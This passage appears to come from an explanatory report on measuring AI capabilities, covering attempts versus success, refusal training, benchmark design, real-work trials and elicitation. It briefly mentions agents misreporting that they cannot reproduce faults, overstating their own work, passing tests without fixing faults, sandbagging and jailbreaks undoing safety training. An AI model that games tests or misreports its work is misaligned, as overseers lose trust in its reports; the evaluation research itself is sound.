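### The protocol and a worked example

Harding and Sharadin turn their account into a five-step protocol:

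1. Decide what counts as doing X, and write many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 under each.
3. Run the model on every query and record the outputs.
4. Use a test fixed in advance to decide which outputs are attempts at X, and throw away the rest.
5. If there is a set of conditions under which the model reliably succeeds on the queries it attempts, conclude that it can do X. If there isn't, conclude that it can't.

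Suppose a tester gives a repair agent 200 faults. The agent makes a genuine attempt at 150 of them and repairs 147, but repairs none of the other 50. Its raw success rate is 147/200, or 73.5%, while its success rate given an attempt is 147/150, or 98%. The raw rate is lower because the agent genuinely attempted only 75% of the faults.

Whether the tester can fairly discard the 50 depends on why the agent didn't attempt them. If its safety training makes it refuse any report that contains the word "password", and the 50 faults are otherwise much like the rest, then 98% is a good estimate of its competence. The tester could confirm this by rewording the reports. But if the agent looked at the 50 hardest faults, got nowhere and replied that it could not reproduce them, discarding them would overstate its competence.

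If the agent had attempted all 200 faults, and its results on the first 150 had stayed the same, its success rate would have been between 73.5% and 98.5%. A claim of 98% for the whole set is near the top of this range, and is reasonable only if there is good evidence that the discarded faults are no harder than the others.

Step 4 also lets a tester cheat by relabelling the three failed attempts as non-attempts, which would raise the score to 147 out of 147. Harding and Sharadin therefore want the tester to register the test for attempts beforehand. It would also help if whoever applied that test didn't know which repairs had worked. Harding and Sharadin also advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of queries. In the example, the tester should publish both percentages and describe the 50 discarded faults. A company that wants its faults fixed should look mostly at the 73.5%,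 while someone worried about misuse of the agent should pay more attention to the 98%.

The distinction also helps explain why different prompts improve results. Harding and Sharadin suggest that showing a model a few solved examples helps it work out which task to attempt. Asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed at a task it is already attempting. In the worked example, the first kind of prompt might raise the 75%, and the second might raise the 98%.

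Step 5 needs two repairs. Read literally, it implies that a program that only prints "hello" has every ability, because the program never attempts anything and so never fails an attempt. The tester should set a minimum number of attempts and report no result if the model makes fewer. The negative conclusion is also too strong, because a tester can try only a few sets of conditions and a better prompt may exist. Failure under all of them shows that the model didn't do X under those conditions. How much more it shows depends on how hard the tester looked for the model's best performance.

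### Where the tested thing ends

When a product refuses a request, it may be unclear whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer. Harding and Sharadin define a language model narrowly, as its architecture and the numbers set by training. They treat everything else as a background condition, including hidden instructions, tools, filters and even the software that splits text into pieces for the model to read. They admit that this definition is largely a convention, and they offer a sensible rule for choosing another, which is to treat anything that stays fixed across all the evaluations as part of the thing tested.

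| Thing tested | What stays fixed | What the tester may vary | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | The trained network | Prompts, tools, harness, filters | What could someone do with a stolen copy? |
| Model with tools | The network, harness and tools | Instructions, time, budget | Which agent should a company build on? |
| Deployed product | All of the above, plus filters and permissions | What the user types | What can a customer get it to do? |

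The same ability can be present in one row and absent in another. Harding and Sharadin imagine a product with a perfect filter that blocks every harmful answer its model produces. They say the model keeps its general ability to produce such answers but lacks the *deployment-specific* one. A company that reports only on the product therefore tells us little about what would happen if somebody stole the model or switched off the filter.

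A system can also have a deployment-specific ability without the general one. Kevin could earn a living by detecting forgeries for an auctioneer who sells only vases that Kevin has memorised. For a claim about a particular deployment, Harding and Sharadin would have the tester consider only changes to the input that could really occur there. An agent that has memorised 200 repairs can look after a system in which only those 200 faults occur, but it can fail once the owner updates the software, and no one could predict that from its record.

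It can also be hard to say whether a prompt reveals an ability or creates one. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a prompt that explains and demonstrates multiplication by repeated addition can enable a model to multiply when it could previously only add. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which require training, but a sufficiently instructive prompt can teach a model some of what it would otherwise learn in training. The conditional analysis excludes prompts that give the model the answer but not prompts that teach the method, since the model's output would then change correctly with the numbers. Allowing these prompts is acceptable as long as the claim mentions the instruction, as in "this model can multiply when its prompt explains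 how".

A tester therefore needs to record the system and the test conditions in detail. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, which builds on Harding and Sharadin, recommends identifying the system's name and version, its architecture where known, and whether it has been fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose). It also recommends recording the means of access, the settings, the tools and the computing budget.

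Harding and Sharadin argue that a fair comparison of two models tests each under the conditions that suit it best, even if the prompts differ. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, gives a similar case with two people who can each memorise a shuffled pack of cards, Mary only while listening to heavy metal and Marty only while listening to classical music. Testing both with the same music would make one of them look incompetent. Using different conditions is right for comparing competence, but a buyer who plans to use one fixed prompt should test both models with that prompt.

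### A model that never tries

Many developers train their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly changes what a model attempts and leaves its underlying abilities intact. Their evidence is that the training changes the model relatively little, a small amount of further training undoes its effects, and jailbreaks get around it.

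The hard case for the conditional analysis is a model trained so well to avoid hate speech that no prompt could ever get it to attempt any. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. The analysis then implies that the model can write hate speech, although it seems more natural to say that the training removed the ability.

This is a modern version of an old objection. In an example from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, Larry has such a strong phobia of red candy that he can't try to take a piece. If he did try, he would succeed, because nothing is wrong with his hands, but he still seems unable to take one.

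Harding and Sharadin reply that they could adopt a fix from Mandelkern and colleagues, which says that somebody can do X if some action is *practically available* to them and they would do X if they tried that action. Mandelkern and colleagues suggest that taking the candy may not be available to Larry. Harding and Sharadin would measure an action's availability to a language model by the total probability the model assigns to outputs that count as performing it. If a model assigns almost no probability to any output that counts as attempting hate speech, the action is hardly available to it, and we can say that it lacks the ability. They also doubt that "if it tried, it would" is definitely true or false of such a model, given how little they mean by "trying".

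Kittle argues that the original repair fails. Mandelkern and colleagues count an action as available, roughly, if the person could reasonably decide on it. But Larry might not know about his phobia, so he could reasonably decide to take a red candy and still be unable to try. Kittle adds that if the extra condition doesn't properly capture being able to try, cases like Larry's remain counterexamples. If it does, it already explains ability by itself, and the "if" clause is redundant.

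Harding and Sharadin's version avoids the unknown phobia problem because probabilities don't depend on what a model could reasonably decide. The dilemma matters less to testers than to philosophers who want a complete definition of ability. Even if we can use availability to determine whether a model will try, testers still need the "if" clause to find out how often its attempts succeed.

Language models normally give every possible output a nonzero probability, so anyone who measures capability by probability has to decide how low the probability must be before the model counts as incapable. The probability also depends on the prompt. An action that is very unlikely under a thousand ordinary prompts may become very likely under a jailbreak nobody has found yet.

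For safety, it is more useful to ask how much effort it would take to get the model to make the attempt. Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring this effort by the computing power needed to bring out the ability through further training. Strictly speaking, they regard the retrained model as a new one. But if a few dollars of training would turn a model that never writes malicious software into one that writes it well, the developer has little reason to consider the original model safe.

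### Other conceptions of capability

*Foundational Challenges* describes other ways to make capability claims precise. One of them, the domain conception, puts a claim in the form f|A ≈ g. Here f is the model, g is the function it is supposed to carry out, such as addition, and A is the set of inputs on which the model's output closely matches g. For example, a claim that a model can add whole numbers of up to six digits does not cover longer numbers.

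This is a good discipline for anyone making a claim. It also handles memorisation fairly well, since a model that memorised 200 answers has the capability only over those 200 questions. But the edges of A are hard to find. In a 2023 study, GPT-4 counted much less accurately when the correct answer was an uncommon number such as 83 than when it was a common one such as 100, and few people would have thought to draw a boundary there. A finite test also can't establish what happens on untested inputs without a further mathematical argument. Finally, the domain conception doesn't distinguish a model that can't add from one that declines to, and the ability to make that distinction is the main advantage of the conditional analysis.

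Under the internal-computation conception, a model can add if some part of its network carries out addition, whether or not that part is ever active. A model that never tries to write malicious software therefore has the capability if it still contains the machinery for doing so. This conception could also distinguish a model that adds from one that looks up answers in a table of 8,100 sums. Researchers can't yet reliably find such machinery in large models, so the conception is more useful as a goal than as a test. Harding and Sharadin leave room for it by allowing evidence from inside the model when behaviour can't settle whether an output was an attempt. *Foundational Challenges* also discusses a statistical conception, which infers hidden abilities from patterns of scores across many models.

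Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, define capability problem by problem. If a model fails a problem in all 128 tries, its true success rate is probably below about 2.3%, and they count the model as incapable of solving that problem. If its success rate is at least 12.5%, or one success in eight tries on average, they count it as capable. They classify anything in between as transitional.

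These thresholds matter when asking whether training creates abilities or only brings them out. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each step right 30% of the time, independently of the others. It will solve the whole problem about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵), so it counts as incapable. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the model will solve the problem about 17% of the time (0.7⁵) and count as capable. Wang and colleagues tested this idea by training models only on single steps in artificial algebra systems, then giving them problems with two to five steps. The product of the single-step success rates strongly predicted success on the whole problem. They conclude that the training produced a new capability, even if it taught the model nothing new about any one step.

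Their definition is easy to apply, but it leaves out too much to serve as a general account. It would count a model that refused all 128 times as incapable, even if the model could have solved the problem. A 12.5% threshold excludes lucky guesses when there are thousands of possible answers, as in their algebra problems, but random guessing scores 25% on questions with four options. *The Master Key Hypothesis* deals with guessing better, because it requires performance to be significantly above a baseline and to hold up when the question is slightly reworded. The right threshold also depends on the task, since succeeding one time in eight may make an agent dangerous at hacking but is a poor rate for repairing faults.

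### The repair claim in testable form

"This agent can repair software faults on its own" could become something like this:

> Version 3 of the agent can repair reported faults in Python web applications of up to 50,000 lines. The agent is a named model in a named harness, with file access, a command line and no internet connection. It receives the written report and no other human help, and may spend up to two hours and $20 on each fault. A repair succeeds if hidden tests for the fault pass, all the earlier tests still pass, and an engineer approves the change without editing it. The agent genuinely attempts at least 95% of faults that were discovered after the developer finished collecting the model's training data, and at least 90% of those attempts succeed.

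The two percentages together imply that the agent repairs at least 85.5% of the faults it receives. The condition about training data makes the agent less likely to have memorised the repairs, though similar faults may have appeared earlier.

The tester also has to say in advance what counts as a genuine attempt. Suppose a bug report says that the site should lock an account after five wrong passwords but never does. If the agent makes a genuine attempt at the repair, changing "five" to "three" in the report should change how the repaired program behaves, but rewording the report or renaming a few variables should not. The tester could make changes like these for each fault and run the agent again.

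This claim would be false of the agent in the worked example. Its 98% success rate is above the required 90%, but it attempted only 75% of the faults, short of the required 95%. A test of whether the same agent could break into websites should drop the 95% condition, because an attacker can keep rewording a request until the agent attempts it.

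## Choosing the environment, from exam questions to real work

The testable version of the repair claim covers only reported faults in Python web applications of up to 50,000 lines. The same agent could do far better or far worse in a different environment. AI systems now outperform published researchers at some programming tasks but still fail most of the small jobs that people pay freelancers to do, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what kind of environment it was measured in.

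### What makes an environment complex

Some repairs need only one change to one file, but others have many *dependent steps*, each relying on the ones before it. The agent has to reproduce the fault, trace it through several programs, change each one, update the database and run the tests. If it gets the cause wrong, its later changes won't fix the fault. Success on long repairs is evidence that an agent can follow a plan and notice its own mistakes, as well as write the correct code that a one-line repair requires.

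An environment may also contain *hidden information*. In the empty-password case, the report described the fault and the code contained the cause. Suppose instead that logins fail only for customers whose employer uses a particular security program, which neither the report nor the code mentions. The agent has to realise that something is missing, then search the server's logs or ask a customer. Success now shows that the agent can investigate a fault as well as repair it. If a tester adds the program's name to the report, the task becomes much easier, even though the code is the same.

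*Other agents* make success harder to interpret. A colleague may edit a file while the agent is repairing it, and an attacker may look for a way around the repair once it is live. A weak agent can succeed because a colleague answers its questions well, and an agent that has kept out past attackers may fail against new ones. A claim about an agent in a shared environment should therefore include who else was involved.

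When an agent takes *irreversible actions*, its success rate on the first try is the one that matters. An agent that works on a copy of the code can try again, but one that deletes customer records or emails 10,000 people can't. The rate of serious accidents also matters more than the average result, and ordinary tests are bad at measuring rare accidents. If an agent destroys something irreplaceable in one repair out of 300, a test on 200 faults has about an even chance of finishing without an accident.

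*Slow or unclear feedback* makes it difficult for anyone, including the agent, to know whether a repair worked. Suppose a fault crashes a website about once a week, at unpredictable times. The agent changes the code, and the site runs for a day without crashing. That would happen about 87% of the time even if the change did nothing. An unrepaired site would also run for three weeks without crashing about 5% of the time. A tester who checks after an hour can judge only whether the change looks plausible.

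Finally, some tasks have *no fixed list of right answers*. A login page either rejects empty passwords or doesn't, but there are thousands of good ways to make its error messages less confusing. Somebody has to judge the result, so success shows that the agent can satisfy those particular judges.

A task can be hard for people even if it has few of these features. Chess has an opponent and long chains of dependent moves, but both players see the whole board and the rules define checkmate exactly. Computers overtook people at it decades ago. Remote executive assistants need much less training than grandmasters, but they deal with forgetful colleagues, missing information and emails they can't unsend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the agents of that time could not reliably do even this relatively low-skill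 work.

### The arithmetic of dependent steps

METR suggested that agents struggled more with stringing many actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for any one of them. This can happen because the chance of making at least one error grows with the number of steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 100-step repair only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), if errors are independent and a single uncorrected error ruins the repair.

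| Success on each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Raising the success rate on each step from 99% to 99.9% would look trivial on a test of single steps. On a 100-step repair, it would raise the chance of completing the whole repair from 37% to 90%. A benchmark of short tasks can therefore seem almost solved while performance on long tasks is still changing fast.

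The calculation rests on two assumptions that are usually wrong. Errors are rarely independent, because an agent that has misunderstood a project will make one mistake after another. Errors do less damage when they are concentrated in the same few repairs. If an agent never errs on half of its repairs and gets each step right 98% of the time on the other half, its average success rate per step is still 99%, but it completes about 57% of the 100-step repairs.

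The assumption that nobody corrects errors is less realistic. Programmers often make mistakes but still produce working software, because tests, error messages and colleagues catch most of them. If the agent errs on 1% of steps but corrects half of its errors in time, its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 61%. If it corrects nine out of ten, the chance is about 90%, the same as if it erred on 0.1% of steps and corrected none.

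How many errors an agent catches depends heavily on its environment. A misspelled variable name often crashes the program and produces an error message with the line number, but no message appears when the agent guesses wrong about what the customer wanted. It may notice that mistake only after emailing 10,000 people, when it is too late to fix. Two tasks with the same number of steps and the same error rate can therefore have very different success rates.

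Developers can also add error correction from outside the agent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports tests on freelance projects in which agents tended to be too optimistic about their own work. The testers added a second agent as a critic, which opened the files, took screenshots and compared the work with the client's brief. The first agent then revised its work until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. This improved results, but the Center doesn't say by how much. However, a critic can only catch errors it can see, and an agent that can't operate a 3D design program is also poorly equipped to inspect a 3D model.

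### Question sets

A question set removes most of the difficulties above. Each question contains all the information the system will get, the answer has no effect on the world, and the tester usually already has the correct answer. Question sets are therefore cheap to run, easy to repeat and identical for every system.

A question set testing the repair claim might show an agent faulty code and ask which of four lines causes the fault. An agent that scores 95% can recognise a cause once somebody has narrowed the search to four lines, but the repair claim requires much more than that. A low score would be more informative, because an agent that can't pick the right line out of four probably won't find it among 50,000.

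Question sets and other automatically scored tests also cover some kinds of work much better than others. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can easily check answers in both fields, which is convenient for testers and for developers who use reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for correct results. Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

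### Simulated workplaces

A simulated workplace gives the agent something to act on, such as a copy of a company's files, a command line and a set of tests. The agent can make a long series of changes that depend on one another, and a mistake does no lasting harm because the tester can restore the copy. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of reported faults in Python projects, is an example.

These tests differ greatly in how much information they give the agent. In one task from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, the agent must write a faster version of part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The instructions specify which functions to leave out, how to treat unusual inputs, and how much faster the new code must run (at least 5,000 times). They even describe the hidden checks. The agent needs great technical skill to pass, but it doesn't have to guess the requirements.

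Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, contrasts this task with its own benchmark, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). More than 20 open-source developers built the benchmark's tasks from work on projects they maintain, each spending over 40 hours per task. The instructions are informal, and the agent has to infer much of what the maintainer expects, such as reusing existing code, following the project's conventions and writing tests that catch real bugs. For instance, if a report describes a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, a thorough agent fixes both.

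FrontierCode is meant to test whether a maintainer would accept an agent's change into the project. Each task has "blocking" criteria, and a change that fails any of them scores zero. Other changes get a weighted score, so a total of 45% does not mean that maintainers would accept 45% of the changes. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, the original version of the benchmark passed bad work much less often than SWE-Bench Pro, an established rival, with an 81% lower false positive rate.

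In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score on FrontierCode 2.0, at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. The following month, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2. The stricter standards also widened the gaps between models. Opus 5.5 led the Chinese model Kimi K3 by 10 percentage points on the previous version and by 28 on this one. Two agents that look almost equally good on tasks with full instructions may still perform very differently without full instructions.

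Agents do better when they can measure their own progress. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. Its makers took the code released with 48 computer science papers and deleted the part that implemented each paper's main idea. An agent then had five hours, without internet access, to write a replacement that outperformed the deleted code. Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of the 48 tasks, or 58%. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon each succeeded on 26, and GPT-6 Astra on 22.

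Differences in how the tasks were set up help explain why Opus 5.5 can beat researchers at their own speciality more than half the time yet score under 50% on ordinary maintenance. The research tasks came with the surrounding code and a clear standard to beat, while the maintainers' standards were partly unwritten. The researchers had also come up with a problem worth solving, which the agents didn't have to do.

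### Projects that clients paid for

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with Scale Labs, tests AI agents on real paid freelance work. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports a sample of 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. The projects include architecture, 3D design, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what the professional delivered. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

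When the index came out, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Less than a year later, the Center reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, and 15.8%, or 38 projects, for Fable 5. (The Decoder gives 16.1% for Fable 5.) Part of the improvement may come from the stronger harnesses the Center used for the newer models. Each agent had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a budget of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5.

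Two projects show how the models failed. One client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's version was much better than those of earlier models, but on closer inspection the prongs were crudely rounded. Another project required a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was a malformed shape without surface detail.

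A tester who only looked at the picture could have counted that bathroom as a success. The Center tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge that opened and inspected the files as a client would. It adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate on four earlier systems matched the human rate of 3.3%. On newer models, the judge passed far more projects than people did. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's when people accepted 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a judge like this can help a developer compare two versions of an agent, but its pass rate is a poor estimate of how much work a client would accept. The problem is milder on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, where the automated grader agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with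 each other.

Success rates on the index were flat or rose slightly with the hours a professional had needed. They should have fallen if long projects were simply longer chains of dependent steps. Current models finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music or trying out a fast-moving video game, which a skilled person does quickly. The hours a person needs are a poor measure of how many steps a machine needs, and an agent that fails almost every time at one kind of step will fail even a short project that includes it.

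Past commissions are still more orderly than live ones, because the client has already written the brief and a professional has shown that the job can be done. Evaluators also assess only the delivered work, so the index provides no evidence about what happens if the client wants changes to the floor plan a month later.

### Live use

In live use, people give agents work that they need done, and a failure wastes somebody's time. METR's 2025 trial is the best-known field experiment of this kind. Sixteen experienced developers worked through 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Otherwise, the developers would have saved AI for the tasks that suit it. They took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI.

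That result applied to models from early 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a February update in which newer data suggested that more recent models materially speed developers up. But METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable, for two reasons related to how useful AI has become.

Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to do it without AI. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer keeps three of the five faster tasks out of the study, the measured saving drops to 14%.

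Many developers now also run several agents at once. Suppose three tasks would take an hour each by hand, but 90 minutes each with agents working on all three at the same time. A study that times each task would record a 50% slowdown, even though the developer finished three hours' work in an hour and a half.

METR has since tried a design that avoids both problems. In its pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on November 30, 2026, everyone had the same task, making a model-training program run faster, so nobody could withhold one. METR randomly gave each participant either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. It counted only the hours in which the person was actively working, up to eight, so time an agent spent working alone did not count against it. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up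 of 1.8 times. However, the pilot covers only one task, which has an unusually clear measure of success. It also compares one AI with another, so it doesn't measure how much either helps compared with working unaided.

AI companies can observe live use on a much larger scale. OpenAI has published two reports on how its researchers use agents. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses this term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

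OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed in November and examined where the agents' performance remains uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, which involve watching a model's training for signs of trouble. They failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model.

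An agent that can do several days of work under the September definition may thus fail more than half of the time at jobs of a few hours, because that definition assumes a well-defined task and a person giving direction. Similarly, the repair claim "can repair faults" does not imply "can repair faults on its own".

### METR's judgement tasks

Much of the most valuable work in research has no quick test. For example, it may take years to find out whether a research question was a good choice. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest evidence on abilities that could speed up AI research. The full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

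Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes two tasks from the update that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The results for evaluation design are hard to reconcile as Newsroom America reports them. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, yet METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Both can be true if a design could clear the bar without being something METR would want to use. On that reading, models improved noticeably in a year but had not yet produced anything of practical value on this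 task. Quoting only one of the two results would be misleading.

Designing an evaluation is hard for many of the reasons given above. The designer has to imagine how a system might cheat or succeed by luck, and may learn of a flaw only months later, when a new model exploits it. Grading philosophical arguments is also hard, even though the format resembles an exam question, with all the text provided and a score as the answer. There is no answer key, and thoughtful people disagree about which arguments are good.

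Tasks like these are also poor measures of progress. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish. If a model's designs get better ratings next year, the model may have improved, or the researchers may have changed their minds about what makes a good evaluation. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied such tests, welcomed the more creative approach and was not surprised that models fell short.

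### Why the settings disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from unwritten quality standards that maintainers and clients care about but automatic tests don't check. In a March 2026 note on SWE-bench, METR argued that project maintainers would reject many of the changes that pass the benchmark's tests. For example, a change may fix the fault but duplicate existing code, which will cause trouble the next time somebody edits one copy and forgets the other.

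Benchmarks also leave out the time people spend checking an agent's work. Suppose an engineer could repair a fault alone in 60 minutes, and needs 20 minutes to check an agent's repair. If the repair is bad, the engineer discards it and starts again. When the agent succeeds half the time, the engineer spends 20 minutes checking and an average of 30 minutes redoing failed repairs. The average total is 50 minutes, which saves only 10. When the agent succeeds a quarter of the time, the average total is 65 minutes, which is longer than the repair would take without the agent.

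An agent saves time only if its success rate is higher than the checking time divided by the time the job would take by hand. Here, with 20 minutes of checking and a 60-minute repair, that threshold is 33%. For an engineer who knows the code well enough to make the repair in 25 minutes, it is 80%. This may partly explain why AI slowed down experienced developers in 2025 even though the same models did well on benchmarks. This calculation also leaves out bad repairs that the engineer fails to spot, which may waste far more than 60 minutes.

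The experienced developers also had context that an agent lacks. Someone who has worked on a project for five years knows why an odd-looking line is there and which customer will complain if it changes. An agent starts with the files and whatever people have told it. Benchmarks can hide this disadvantage if the people in the comparison are newcomers too. METR, for example, timed human contractors on the tasks in its time-horizon suite. A repair that takes a contractor four hours might take the maintainer 40 minutes, so an agent that matches the contractor could still be much worse than the person it would work for.

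The selection of tasks affects results in every setting. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out in April 2026 that most AI benchmarks consist of well-defined, self-contained and easily verified tasks, unlike much of what people do at work. Testers choose such tasks because they need to score thousands of attempts fairly. But an agent's success rate is likely to be higher on faults that come with a reliable test than on all faults.

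Live use has its own selection problem, because people change what they ask for as agents improve. Suppose an agent's success rate rises in a year from 70% to 90% on easy tasks and from 20% to 45% on hard ones. If a fifth of requests were hard at first, its overall success rate was 60%. If four fifths are hard a year later, its overall rate has fallen to 54%, even though the agent improved on both kinds of task. OpenAI says its researchers now give agents increasingly complex tasks, so an overall success rate from inside the company can't be fairly compared with last year's without a breakdown by type of task.

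### Is the gap closing?

There is a strong case that AI performance on real work is catching up with performance on benchmarks, because AI systems are improving on some of the least exam-like tests available. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in less than a year. Over about the same length of time, METR's developer trials went from showing a slowdown with AI to showing a likely speed-up, and the latest estimate probably understates the speed-up because developers withheld some tasks. Models also went from clearly below METR's bar on evaluation design to slightly above it.

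More detailed instructions may also close part of the gap without a better model. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a March 2026 essay by a METR staff member, estimated that agents could already handle certain extremely well-specified software tasks that take people more than a hundred hours. A company that learns to write such specifications could get much more out of its current agents, though writing them takes skill.

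Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap persists and is growing. He compared benchmark-based estimates of the length of task AI systems can complete 80% of the time with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He attributes the difference to benchmarks using clearly defined tasks and leaving out the complications of real work. OpenAI's November report supports the direction of his argument, since the company's models did worse on tasks from employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite.

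The size of Naam's ratios is much less certain. He estimated his benchmark figures by converting them from a different index of AI performance, so they depend on the conversion holding for the newest models. He also acknowledges the objection that some real tasks may be impossible, such as finding a bug that doesn't exist or speeding up a program that is already as fast as it can be. Benchmark makers try to remove such tasks, but in live use each one counts as a failure, even though a person would have failed too. With enough impossible requests, no agent could reach an 80% success rate at any task length.

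The two sides are partly measuring different things. AI systems are getting better at real work, and very quickly on the freelance projects, but this doesn't show whether the difference between benchmark and real-work results is shrinking, because benchmark results are rising too. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same unfiltered list of requests and the same access to files and colleagues, and would count the time spent checking. The owner of a repair agent could do this on a small scale by taking the next hundred faults that customers report, including the vague and impossible ones, and randomly assigning half to the agent and half to the engineers.

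## Getting a system's best performance and spotting false success

Suppose the owner of the repair agent runs that trial, and the agent appears to fix 20 of the 50 faults. The 30 failures show only what the agent did with one prompt, one set of tools and one budget. It might have fixed ten more with another hour or with permission to restart the server. The 20 successes also need checking, because an agent can sometimes pass a test without fixing the fault.

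*Elicitation* is the work of finding the conditions in which a system performs at its best. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim without a description of the elicitation "is really just a claim about a testing configuration". *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training.

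### What each choice adds and costs

A new prompt is the easiest thing to try. It may clear up a simple misunderstanding, such as an agent describing a repair when the tester wanted it to edit the code. But prompts have unpredictable effects. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tried sixteen sets of instructions on several models. Some of the instructions were unrelated to the task, such as Bible verses, and some of those raised scores too.

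Trying many prompts and reporting the best score can also overstate a system's performance. If twenty prompts all have a true success rate of 50%, and the tester tries each on 50 faults, the best one will score about 63% on average through luck alone. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, therefore recommends adjusting prompts on one set of tasks and reporting results on another. It suggests keeping 20–30% of the tasks for the final result. With 200 faults, that leaves only 40 to 60, which makes the final figure less precise than if all 200 were used.

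Tools can turn an impossible task into an easy one. An agent without a command line can't run the tests that would expose its mistake. Building a better harness takes much more work and doesn't always help. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two commercial harnesses with METR's own simpler or more general ones. It compared them by time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an agent completes about half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code in 50.7% of METR's repeated resamples of the data, or about half. GPT-5 did better in Codex in only 14.5%.

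METR points out that people mostly use these products interactively. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering more help, though no user was present. The result covers only two models and one suite of tasks, and Anthropic had a different experience with long programming jobs. METR also found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks, which no improvement to the agent would have fixed.

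The computing budget is often a cap on *tokens*, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. An agent that hits the cap fails, even if it was about to succeed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the caps on several benchmarks and let models submit answers repeatedly. The table gives average gains across six models, in percentage points.

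| Benchmark | Usual cap (tokens) | New cap | Gain from the higher cap | Gain from resubmitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
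| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

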